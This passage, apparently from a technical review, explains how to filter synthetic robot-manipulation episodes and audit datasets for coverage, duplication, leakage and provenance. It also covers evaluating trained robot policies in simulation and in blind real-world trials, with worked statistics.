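| VideoCon-Physics, a model trained to judge physics in video | 23.0% |
| RoboCurate's first step alone | 24.2% |
| First step, then similarity of the raw video features | 26.0% |
| First step, then the trained classifier | 29.3% |

The filters that judged only the video made little or no difference. Comparing raw features helped a little, and training the classifier on matched and mismatched pairs helped more. Success also rose with a stricter cut-off, from 25.2% at 0.10 to 29.3% at 0.50. The researchers report no stricter setting, so 0.50 may not be the best.

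A smaller test shows why judging the video isn't enough. Kim and colleagues inspected 400 synthetic episodes by hand and found 27 with an accurate video but inconsistent actions. The Gemini judge rejected one of them (3.7%), and RoboCurate rejected 19 (70.4%). The comparison covers only faulty episodes, so it doesn't show how many good ones each filter would have dropped.

On real robots, the researchers used the classifier to choose between videos. They generated four candidates for each synthetic episode and kept the one with the highest probability of a match. The comparison policy learned from a single candidate per episode:

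| Task | Real data only | One candidate | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLEX humanoid: move a can | 25.0% | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| ALLEX: move a cup (new object) | 16.7% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| ALLEX: pour from a can (new behaviour) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| OpenArm humanoid: lift a familiar object | 37.5% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| OpenArm: lift a box (new object) | 6.3% | 9.4% | 15.6% |

The 179.9% gain reported in the abstract is the rise in ALLEX's average from 13.9% to 38.9%, which is large enough to be convincing. The improvement from choosing between candidates is less certain because it rests on few successes. It amounts to two or three more in 24 trials on each ALLEX task, and five instead of three in 32 trials on the box. Still, choosing the best of four candidates did better on all five tasks, though it requires generating four times as many videos.

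RoboCurate needs a simulated copy of the robot and enough real episodes to train the classifier. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same filter in the data pipeline of another robot model, where it runs after a video-quality filter.

### Checking actions without a simulator

Zhou and colleagues check the actions without a replay. They use a world action model, which generates a video and its actions together. A separate IDM then infers actions from the same video, and the episode passes if the two sets are close enough:

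$$E=\operatorname{mean}\,\bigl(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{IDM}}\bigr)^2\le\eta$$

The limit $\eta$ stays fixed throughout training. This check wouldn't work for DreamGen's episodes, because their actions already come from an IDM. The same IDM would produce the same actions again, so a developer would need a second one that makes different errors.

Zhou and colleagues trained their model on its own accepted episodes for four rounds. On seven simulated tasks that it hadn't been trained on, success rose from 26.9% to 68.0%. The same base model reached 31.6% after an equal number of ordinary training steps. On a real Franka arm, success on three new tasks rose from 6 of 30 trials to 23 of 30. The simulated tests used the same scenes for which the model had generated its training episodes, so they don't measure how well it would do in new scenes.

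### Checking touch

An episode with touch signals can have a fault that no camera shows. If the tactile sensors register the mug half a second before the fingers reach it, the policy learns the wrong link between touch and movement. Wang, Jiang and colleagues generate video from two cameras together with the deformation of the soft sensor surfaces on the gripper, then check the touch signals in three ways:

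- A small vision-language model marks the wrist-camera frames in which the gripper touches the object. The sensor surfaces have to deform at the same times.
- A network trained on tactile data fills in hidden parts of the signal. A large error means that the signal doesn't look like a real sensor reading.
- Another network estimates the force, and a language model judges whether it suits the task. A force that is right for pressing a charger into place could crush an egg.

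The study trained four policies on five real tasks, including picking up a potato chip and erasing a whiteboard. Average success was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone, 22.9% with an equal number of unfiltered synthetic ones, and 33.8% with filtered ones. On the whiteboard task, unfiltered data cut π0.5's success rate from 21.7% to 1.7%, while filtered data raised it to 30.0%.

The researchers tested the filters separately for one policy that uses touch. Its success rate was 33.3% without filtering, 43.3% with the video checks, and 51.7% with both video and touch checks. Most of the gain from the touch checks came from erasing the whiteboard and pulling back a toy car, while picking up the chip didn't improve. When the researchers kept the accepted episodes but replaced the touch signals with readings of no contact, success fell to 26.0%, below the 31.3% for real demonstrations alone. Episodes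 with good video but wrong touch signals may therefore be worse than no synthetic episodes.

The touch checks also make mistakes. In a test on 460 valid recordings and a damaged copy of each, the checks accepted 92.6% of the valid recordings and about 35% of the damaged ones. The damage included added false contact and scaled signals. A simpler method, which rejected only forces outside the range seen in valid recordings, accepted nearly 97% of the damaged copies. Neither method checks the actions, which VeriTouch infers only after an episode has passed.

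### What a filter lets through

Even a good filter leaves faulty episodes behind. Suppose a developer has 10,000 episodes, of which 30% are faulty, and a filter that passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the faulty ones. It keeps 6,300 good episodes and 600 faulty ones, 6,900 in all, and the faulty share is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7\times 0.9}=8.7\%$$

The filter has also thrown away 700 good episodes, possibly including many of the hard scenes.

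Published checks are less accurate than this example. The rates below follow from their reported precision and recall, on the assumption that the figures for the video judges count a pass as the positive answer. The last column applies them to the same 10,000 episodes:

| Check | Good ones that pass | Faulty ones that pass | Faulty share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90.0% | 20.0% | 8.7% |
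| VeriTouch's touch checks | 92.6% | 35.4% | 14.1% |
| VeriTouch's fine-tuned video judge | 82.3% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| RoboCurate's classifier, set to keep 75% of matching pairs | 75.0% | 42.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a video judge | 96.0% | 64.6% | 22.4% |

The tests differ too much to rank the checks. RoboCurate's mismatched pairs include clips of the same episode that start only a few frames apart, and these mismatches are probably harder to detect than many real IDM errors. But the figures show that developers can't assume the data left after one of these checks is clean.

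A second check helps if it detects faults that the first one misses. In the example, a second filter with the same pass rates, but mistakes unrelated to the first filter's, would leave 5,670 good episodes and 120 faulty ones, a faulty share of 2.1%. If it instead passed the same 600 faulty episodes and still dropped a tenth of the good ones, the faulty share would rise to 9.6%. A check that uses the actions therefore complements a video judge better than a second video judge does.

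## Checking the whole dataset

A dataset can train a poor policy even if every episode in it is correct. If the mug's handle points left in every episode, the policy won't learn to grasp a handle that points right, but checking each episode separately won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires measuring the episodes together.

### Coverage and balance

The simplest check is to compare the dataset a developer planned with the one the pipeline produced. Al-Bustami and Kwon planned for 30% of their navigation episodes to start at points spread across the whole floor, often far from the target. Only 14 of the 1,174 episodes (1.2%) do, because their lists of starting points covered only part of the floor space. The episodes were also unevenly split between buildings, with 700 from the office and 52 from the hospital. A policy trained on this data could score well on average while failing at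 nearly every distant start in the hospital.

Developers should also measure variation in properties they never meant to vary. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 50,000 episodes in which members of the public steered a simulated Franka arm through a web browser. *AXIS held-out 20*, a related benchmark, found that the robot's starting pose in its demonstrations varied by only 0.22 degrees and 1.8 mm. It also reports that pre-training on AXIS data lowered the LIBERO-Plus score by 30.9 points when the arm started in a different position, and attributes the drop to the pre-training data. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 3.8 points on the same kind of change. Different training runs may explain the disagreement, but a check of the starting poses would have shown their narrow range before training.

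Balance matters for actions as well as scenes. Habacivch (2026), in *PrismVLA ProcTHOR data engine*, estimates that "move forward" makes up about 64% of the steps in common navigation datasets. A policy that always drives forward would match that share of the recorded actions, and Habacivch warns that small VLAs can end up doing this. Sampling the other steps 1.8 times as often would reduce forward steps to about half of the training sample. Habacivch's remedy is to generate more routes with many turns in a simulator, though no test results accompany it. Too much rebalancing could make a robot turn in a straight corridor.

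If the scene predicts the task, a policy can learn to ignore its instruction. A table of how often each task appears in each kitchen shows these links. Suppose a dataset has two equally common tasks. Guessing the task from the kitchen alone would be right half the time if the two were unrelated. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the policy can usually choose the right task without using the instruction. The same test works for camera positions and object colours.

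### Near-duplicates

An episode count overstates variety when many episodes are nearly the same. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, propose a measure called diversity entropy. They take the first, middle and last frames of each episode and use CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, to turn them into a list of numbers $x_i$. For $n$ episodes, the entropy is

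$$H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K(x_i,x_j)\right)$$

where the similarity $K$ is 1 for identical episodes and close to 0 for very different ones. The inner average is roughly the share of the dataset that resembles episode $i$, so $e^H$ works as an effective number of distinct episodes. If a dataset of 1,000 episodes contained ten demonstrations copied 100 times each, every episode would resemble a tenth of the dataset and $e^H$ would be 10.

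Xiao and colleagues calculated the entropy of 21 public datasets. One set of 435 door-opening episodes scored 5.27, equivalent to about 194 distinct episodes. In 18 of the 21 datasets, though, this effective number is more than 90% of the actual count, and a set of 50 episodes scores exactly $\log 50$. The similarity function seems so narrow that small differences make an episode count as new, so the entropy measures little more than dataset size. A developer could widen the function until known near-copies count as copies, but three frames would still show little of the actions between them.

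Xiao and colleagues tested whether a separate learnability score predicts a policy's success, but did not test the entropy this way. The score combines how widely a task's episodes vary with how easy they are to memorise. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO data and compared the score with each task's rise in success. The rank correlation was 0.80 over 60 results, 20 of which came from a combined dataset that reused tasks from two others. Within single groups of LIBERO tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.68, so the score is better at separating groups than at ranking similar tasks.

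They also recorded two sets of 50 real demonstrations of picking up a red cube. The varied set raised success by 26 points and the repetitive one by 18, and the varied set also had the higher learnability score (0.165 versus 0.158). With only two datasets, random scores would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

### Estimating each episode's effect

Diversity measures don't show whether an episode helps the policy. The direct test would be to remove it, train again and compare, which is too expensive to repeat for every episode. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate the effect from one trained policy and a few trials:

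$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{u\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{v\in\xi}\psi(u,v)$$

Here $\xi$ is a training episode, $\tau_i$ is one of $m$ trials of $T$ steps, and $R_i$ is 1 if that trial succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $\psi(u,v)$ estimates how much giving more weight to training step $v$ would raise the probability of the action the policy took at step $u$. A developer can compute it from the network's gradients without retraining. If the arm knocks over the glass in several trials, the demonstrations that made those movements more likely get negative scores, and the developer can drop the lowest-scoring ones.

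Agia and colleagues tried this on a real Franka arm, using 25 trials to score the demonstrations and 25 to test each new policy. In one task, the robot tucked a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third lifted it into position first. The policy learned only to slide, and failed every time once the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution. Training on a selection made with CUPID raised success to between 84% and 88%. In another task, the robot pulled a book from a shelf, and the background colour was linked to the direction of the pull. Training on CUPID's selection raised success there from 44% to 84%.

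The scoring trials already used the altered bin, and the bin result depended on that. CUPID couldn't have identified sliding as the weaker strategy from trials in which sliding worked.

The benefit also varied by task. On the simulated task Lift, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, but on Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. A developer therefore can't assume that the same fraction of every dataset can be removed, and CUPID doesn't determine how much to remove.

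Adding up separate scores misses interactions between episodes. If only two episodes show a mug with its handle against the wall, removing one may do little harm, but removing both leaves the dataset with no example of that case. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the experiments used at most 300 demonstrations per task. *DataMIL* (2025), which selects useful episodes from large existing datasets, reports better policies than earlier selection methods but needs several times as much computing as training on all the data. Its tests mostly covered one target task at a time.

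For a million synthetic episodes, scoring groups would be more practical, such as all episodes from one script or one human demonstration. Small policies could also do the scoring. Agia and colleagues used small single-task policies to select data that also improved π0, which suggests that a large pre-trained VLA doesn't learn to ignore bad demonstrations by itself.

### Whether noise averages out

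People's ratings of demonstrations are an imperfect guide to their value for training. In Agia and colleagues' simulated tests, a method that favoured high-quality demonstrations selected the ones people had rated best, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. In the bin task, the quality-based method wrongly treated the more varied lifting demonstrations as poor and kept too many of the sliding ones.

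Axis Robotics (2026), the company behind AXIS, goes further. Its press release rejects the assumption that demonstrations must be nearly perfect, and argues that noise averages out when a large, diverse crowd makes uncorrelated errors. The argument is sound for an average. Suppose each of $n$ demonstrations has an error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

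$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 100 people each miss the ideal grasp by about 1 cm in unrelated directions, the average of their grasps is off by about 1 mm. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, the average is off by about 5 mm, even with a million demonstrations. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares, such as grasping 1 cm too low.

Episodes generated by one planner often share the same errors. If a stored grasp is 1 cm off, every episode that uses it repeats the mistake. Al-Bustami and Kwon's controller typically stopped just inside the 1-metre limit whether it started near the target or far away, so more episodes would only repeat this behavior. Crowd contributors can share errors too, since they use the same browser controls and starting pose.

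For the noise to cancel, the policy also has to average over it. A network trained with squared error does this, but a flow-matching policy such as π0.5 can reproduce the noise instead.

The evidence for Axis Robotics' claim is weaker than the press release implies. Pre-training on AXIS raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-Plus from 83.9% to 88.8%, while pre-training on the same number of RoboCasa episodes lowered it to 57.5%. But before training, Zhao and colleagues removed failed attempts, corrupted frames and idle stretches from AXIS, and smoothed the rest, cutting the average jerk by 80.8%. Their main experiments don't compare filtered with unfiltered data, so they show that a cleaned crowd dataset can help, but not whether the noise was harmless.

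Cleaning can also damage episodes. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, all the raw demonstrations succeeded when replayed, but only 86.2% did after smoothing and resampling, so success checks need to be repeated after the last change to the actions.

The better choice probably depends on how much precision the task requires. Poor demonstrations seemed to hurt performance when Agia and colleagues' robot had to tie a rope around a cleat, but they did little harm on the Lift task. A reasonable policy is to remove clear faults from the whole dataset, keep varied but successful episodes for pre-training, and select episodes more strictly for fine-tuning on precise tasks.

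### Leakage between training and test

A policy can seem to handle new situations because the test repeats its training data. This overlap occurred in a public dataset of a simulated arm picking up cubes. Its developers test policies on five random seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates each starting arrangement. An audit found that their first training subset, made from 100 demonstrations, included test seeds.

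The developers reclassified the results from that subset as a pilot that had exposed the leak but couldn't support final claims. They then read the seed stored with each demonstration in the full set of 1,000 and removed the five episodes that matched the test. The remaining episodes gave 62,681 training samples. The early subset is still available, but only for diagnostic comparisons.

Even a small leak can change a result. If a policy succeeds in 95% of familiar arrangements and 60% of new ones, and a fifth of the test arrangements are familiar, it scores 67% instead of 60%. The extra seven points could put it ahead of a policy that handles new arrangements better.

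What to hold out depends on the claim that the test has to support:

| Claim | Keep out of training | A leak to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The policy handles new arrangements | every episode made from a test seed | the same arrangement under a different seed |
| It handles new mugs | the 3D models of all test mugs | a test mug that only changed colour |
| It handles new kitchens | every episode set in a test kitchen | training scenes built from photographs of a test kitchen |

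Al-Bustami and Kwon hold out some object categories and some instruction wording, but all four of their buildings appear in both the training and test data. Their test can therefore measure how well a policy handles new objects and wording, but not new buildings.

All versions of an episode also have to stay on the same side of the training/test split. If one human demonstration becomes 100 synthetic episodes, or one movement appears with 15 different robot arms, a random split will put near-copies in both sets. Developers therefore have to split the original episodes before making copies. Trials used to choose training data, as in CUPID, shouldn't count towards the final score either, so developers need a third set of scenes for those trials.

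Comparing the stored object positions would catch mismatches that comparing seeds would miss. When the cube dataset's developers replayed demonstrations on a GPU, the simulator ignored the settings that should have restored the original arrangements.

### Provenance and legal duties

None of these splits is possible unless each episode carries a record of its origin. The record should include:

- the simulator or video model and its version, the seed, and the resulting object positions
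- the scene and object files, with their licences
- the person, planner or policy that produced the actions, and any episode it was adapted from
- every filter and cleaning step, and the number of attempts rejected

Each episode also needs a permanent identifier. *AXIS held-out 20* warns against matching records by episode number because every new build of the dataset renumbers the episodes. For two of its tasks, one with 1,280 rendered episodes and the other with 40, the file linking rendered episodes to the original attempts was empty. The developers had to recover the links by comparing trajectories. When they tested this method on a task whose links they knew, it got all 401 links right.

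Licence restrictions on a simulator's visual assets can also apply to the videos it renders. The cube dataset's code is licensed for commercial use, but its developers limited the trajectories and videos to non-commercial use because the simulator's visual assets have that restriction.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes much of this good practice a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It covers the origin and preparation of training, validation and test data, including synthetic episodes, and requires developers to look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, so a developer who trained a kitchen robot only in large simulated kitchens might have to justify selling it for small ones. Whether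 a robot counts as high-risk depends on what its AI does and which product-safety law covers it.

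## Testing the trained policy

A policy trained on a carefully checked dataset can still fail at its task, so developers also have to test the policy. Real trials are slow and expensive, and Wang and colleagues note in their data survey that most VLA benchmarks therefore run in simulation. A simulated score is useful only if it predicts how the policy will perform on a real robot, which is harder to establish when the policy also learned in simulation.

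### When training and test share a simulator

Testing a policy in the simulator it learned from can hide the simulator's errors. If every simulated mug is less slippery than a wet real one, a light grip that would drop the real mug holds in the test, and the policy scores well. New simulated mugs and kitchens don't reveal the problem, because they have the same friction. Using the same success check in training and testing, or a simulator that leaves out motor delay, can hide other faults in the same way.

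A policy trained on real recordings has the opposite problem. It may grip a real mug firmly enough but fail to recognise a rendered one. Simulated tests can therefore overrate policies trained in simulation and underrate policies trained on real data.

The mismatch between simulated and real tests can be large. In a pre-training comparison by Tian and colleagues, simulated data from RoboCasa and real data from AgiBot World gave similar results on the easier simulated tests (50.0% and 52.5%). But on the two real tasks, the RoboCasa version succeeded in 11 of 60 trials and the AgiBot World version in 33, a difference too large to be chance.

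The simulated tests used RoboTwin 2.0 rather than RoboCasa's own simulator, so simulated scores can mislead even when the training data and the tests come from different simulators. The comparison with Open X-Embodiment, another real dataset, is even more striking, since training on RoboCasa scored 17.5 points higher in simulation but 20 points lower on the real robot.

Ai2's tests of MolmoBot show a similar pattern. *MolmoB0T* reports that MolmoBot averaged 64.1% in simulation, while π0.5, which learned from real data, averaged 10.0%. MolmoBot's score was more than six times π0.5's in simulation but only about twice π0.5's on the real arm (79.2% against 39.2%).

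The two sets of tasks differ, so these averages aren't directly comparable. The simulated average includes picking up objects and placing them next to others, while the real trials only involved putting objects in or on something. The time limit was 20 or 40 seconds in simulation and 60 seconds on the real arm. An attempt in simulation also counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it then undid it. On the simulated task closest to the real trials, putting an object into a receptacle, π0.5 scored 11.7%, still far below its real result.

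Training π0.5 further on MolmoBot-Data raised its average score in simulation from 10.0% to 36.0%, so much of its original low score seems to come from unfamiliarity with the simulator. Ai2 also tried to make its test less like the training data by switching to a different renderer. MolmoBot's success at picking up varied objects fell only from 66.8% to 64.0%, although a new renderer changes only the images and not the physics.

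### Correlation and rank agreement

To find out whether a simulator's scores can be trusted, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, use two measures of agreement. If policy $i$ scores $R_i$ on the real robot and $S_i$ in simulation, the Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

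where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when the scores are unrelated. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), describes how serious the ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert\cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{simulation ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\bigr]$$

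For each of the $N$ policies, this metric takes the largest difference in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there is none. It then averages these $N$ values.

Tian and colleagues' four pre-training datasets can serve as an example, with the two real tasks averaged:

| Pre-training data | Simulated score | Real score |
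|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| RoboCasa | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| AgiBot World | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| InternData-A1 | 60.0% | 75.0% |

The correlation is 0.53. The simulator puts only one pair in the wrong order, Open X-Embodiment and RoboCasa, whose real scores differ by 20 points. Each contributes 20 points and the other two contribute nothing, so the MMRV is 40 / 4 = 10 points, or 0.10.

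Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rate is correct. A simulator that gave every policy half its real success rate would have a perfect correlation and no ranking mistakes. It would help a developer choose between two policies but wouldn't show whether the better one is reliable enough to use in a kitchen.

### Simulated copies of real scenes

SIMPLER, released in 2024, was an early effort to predict real-world results in simulation. Jain and colleagues credit it with first showing that simulation can evaluate manipulation policies trained for real robots. SIMPLER pastes the background from a real photograph behind the simulated robot and objects. This doesn't work for the wrist cameras that most recent VLAs use, because the background has to change as the camera moves. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER's scores also don't correlate strongly with the real-world performance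 of recent general-purpose policies.

PolaRiS rebuilds the whole scene in 3D. A person films the room for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into Gaussian splats for rendering images and a mesh for simulating physics. A separate model generates the objects from photographs. A new test scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

Jain and colleagues built copies of six real scenes at two universities, each with its own task, such as putting a cup on a cutting board. They ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy. The policies were versions of π0, π0.5 and a related model, all trained on the DROID platform, a Franka arm with a standard set of cameras. They gave partial credit for steps such as reaching the cup and lifting it.

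The correlation averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, and the lowest was 0.81. LIBERO scores predicted real performance much less well: nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. The error between predicted and recorded actions also correlated poorly with real performance, which is further evidence that a low imitation loss doesn't make a good policy.

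These correlations depend on extra training before the test. The researchers trained each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much of it also reduced the correlation. The tested policy therefore differs slightly from the one a developer would put on the robot.

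The researchers thought the step was necessary mainly because real and simulated images differ. To test this, they combined images from one setting with arm motion from the other. Performance didn't drop when the policy received real images and the arm followed simulated motion, but it fell by about 25% over three tasks when the policy received simulated images and the arm moved as the real one did.

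The two tests are weaker evidence about physics than they seem. In the first, the gripper still touched real objects, so simulated friction and contact did not affect the result. In the second, the objects were simulated, so unrealistic contact could explain some of the drop.

The sample is also small. With only five policies, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.99. Agreement in all six scenes makes a fluke less likely, but every scene tests the same five policies. These policies also learned mostly from real data. The correlation might not hold if half of them had trained in Isaac Sim, the simulator that PolaRiS uses, because the test might then inflate their scores.

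PolaRiS covers only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues say it doesn't entirely replace real trials. World Labs makes the broader claim that its own reconstructed scenes predict both which policies do better and where they fail. Independent paired trials would make that claim more convincing.

### Tests inside a world model

A world model can also replace the simulator in testing, as it does in reinforcement learning. This avoids having to build the scene or add special physics for cloth or liquid. But a world model that generates video of a successful grasp regardless of how the fingers move would give every policy a high score.

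Jain and colleagues tried this with Ctrl-World, an open video model, and had people score the videos. The model often hallucinated when the gripper touched an object, which led to clear ranking mistakes and an MMRV of 0.22.

Training a world model to respond correctly to small changes in the action improves the agreement between its success rates and real ones. In *Learning What Actions Change*, the AFFECT method raised one model's correlation with real success rates on the DROID platform from 0.47 to 0.79, and a second model's from 0.43 to 0.58. People counted a generated attempt as successful only if the task clearly succeeded and the object stayed visible throughout.

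The experiment used four policy checkpoints, two tasks and 12 episodes per checkpoint. A success rate from 12 episodes has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points, so the correlations are uncertain. The improvement is still plausible because AFFECT raised the correlation for both models on all three robots, one of them simulated. For now, world models seem better suited to discarding weak policies early than to choosing between two good ones.

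### Blind trials on real robots

Real trials avoid the simulator's errors but have their own sources of bias. A person who knows which policy is running may set the mug down with its handle at a convenient angle, or count a doubtful attempt as a success. Changes in the room can also bias the comparison, such as different lighting when one policy runs in the morning and another in the evening.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems with blind pairwise comparisons. An evaluator at one of seven universities chooses a scene and a task, and a central server assigns two policies at random. Both policies run on remote computers, so the evaluator sees only their network addresses. The evaluator runs them in turn from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which was better and why.

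The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Two policies of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a policy whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's has a 73% chance. The model assumes all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but a comparison on a very easy task gives little evidence of which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of the task and for how well each policy suits it.

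RoboArena's evaluators made 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The policies' average scores across all attempts served as the reference ranking. RoboArena's rankings matched it better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

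The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena because the reference ranking comes from the same tasks and scenes, but it is still a good argument for testing on varied tasks. Hundreds of tasks chosen by different people are less likely to suit one policy by chance than seventeen tasks in a few rooms.

Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. Progress scores can also hide a consistent failure. A policy that always reaches the mug, lifts it and then drops it might earn two thirds of the marks without ever completing the task.

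### Changing one thing at a time

RoboArena can show that one policy is better than another, but it can't easily show why, because the task, the room and the camera all change between comparisons. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend running smaller controlled tests alongside RoboArena. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which also compares policies in pairs on real robots, makes the same criticism and adds that RoboArena uses only one type of robot. Wang and colleagues find the same problem in many benchmarks, where harder tasks come with more varied scenes.

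A controlled test starts from conditions like those in the training data and changes one factor at a time. For the mug task, with invented results, it might look like this:

| Condition | Successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|
| Familiar mug, kitchen and wording | 24 |
| New mug | 22 |
| New kitchen | 21 |
| New wording | 12 |

The drops for the new mug and the new kitchen could be due to chance. The drop for the new wording is too large to be chance, so the developer should look at the instructions in the training data before generating more kitchens. A final stage should change everything at once, because a policy might handle a new mug and dim light separately but fail when they occur together.

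The new conditions also have to be really new to the policy, without leaked test seeds or objects from the training data.

Tests of whether a policy follows instructions need particular care, because a policy can often succeed without following them. Ai2's kitchen tests for MolmoBot used two bowls, and half of the first eight tasks were made harder by placing the object closer to the wrong one. But the brown bowl was the right destination in nine of the ten tasks, so a policy that always used it would have chosen correctly 90% of the time without understanding the instructions. The workroom tests were better designed. Each of five objects had to go once into a tray and once into a box, so a policy that always chose the tray would have been wrong half the time.

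For safety, RoboArena runs each new policy in a few test scenes, with a trained person ready to stop the robot, before sending it to other evaluators.

### What 30 trials can show

Suppose a policy puts the mug in the sink in 18 of 30 trials. The observed success rate $\hat p$ is 60%, but the true rate could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$:

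$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 18 successes in 30 trials, the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. It narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30 | 42% to 75% |
| 60 | 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 180 | 300 | 54% to 65% |
| 600 | 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 60% and 70%, a developer needs about 360 trials of each policy. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, those 720 trials take 24 hours of robot time.

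Running both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed to compare them. Suppose that in 30 matched pairs, both policies succeed 12 times, both fail 9 times, only policy A succeeds 8 times, and only policy B succeeds once. Only the nine pairs with different outcomes provide evidence that one policy is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 20 successes with 13 would give a probability of about 7%.

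Choosing the best of several policies also inflates its score. If five policies all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 30 trials, the highest score will average about 70%. The developer should test the chosen policy again in new trials and report only those results.

Simulation makes large samples easy to collect. Ai2 ran about 1,000 episodes for most of its tasks, which gives confidence intervals of roughly 3 percentage points either way. But these intervals only cover success rates in the simulator and don't account for how the rates might differ in a real kitchen.

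### When nothing goes wrong

Rare accidents need many more trials than ordinary failures. Suppose the arm completes 300 independent trials without hitting the glass. If it hits the glass with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing no collision at all is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

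The test therefore shows only that the collision rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a robot that carried 50 mugs a day would hit a glass about every other day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a collision.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty trials in each of ten kitchens are less informative than one trial in each of 300, because trials in the same kitchen tend to have similar results. If $m$ trials share a kitchen and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of trials is roughly

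$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $n=300$, $m=30$ and $\rho=0.1$, the effective sample size is about 77, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. π0.5's successes ranged from 3 to 19 out of 30 across Ai2's four rooms, so results from four rooms are a poor guide to a fifth.

### Simulators as safety evidence

Few developers can stage thousands of near-collisions with a real robot, and makers of self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Regulators of automated driving therefore accept simulated tests as part of the safety evidence, but they require the manufacturer to show that the simulator is credible.

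The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, list five properties of a simulator to assess: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits its purpose. The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions and limits, compare its results with physical tests, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules, take the same approach.

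These rules concern simulators used for testing, not training data. They don't prevent a manufacturer from training on episodes from a crude simulator, provided the evidence about the finished system is credible. They apply to road vehicles, not robot arms.

Requiring a simulator to suit its purpose would still be useful for robot arms. PolaRiS uses Isaac Sim's default contact settings, and users can estimate the objects' masses themselves. These settings and estimates may be accurate enough to rank policies by how well they move a cup. But a developer would have to compare simulated contact forces with measured ones before claiming that an arm never hits a glass hard enough to break it.
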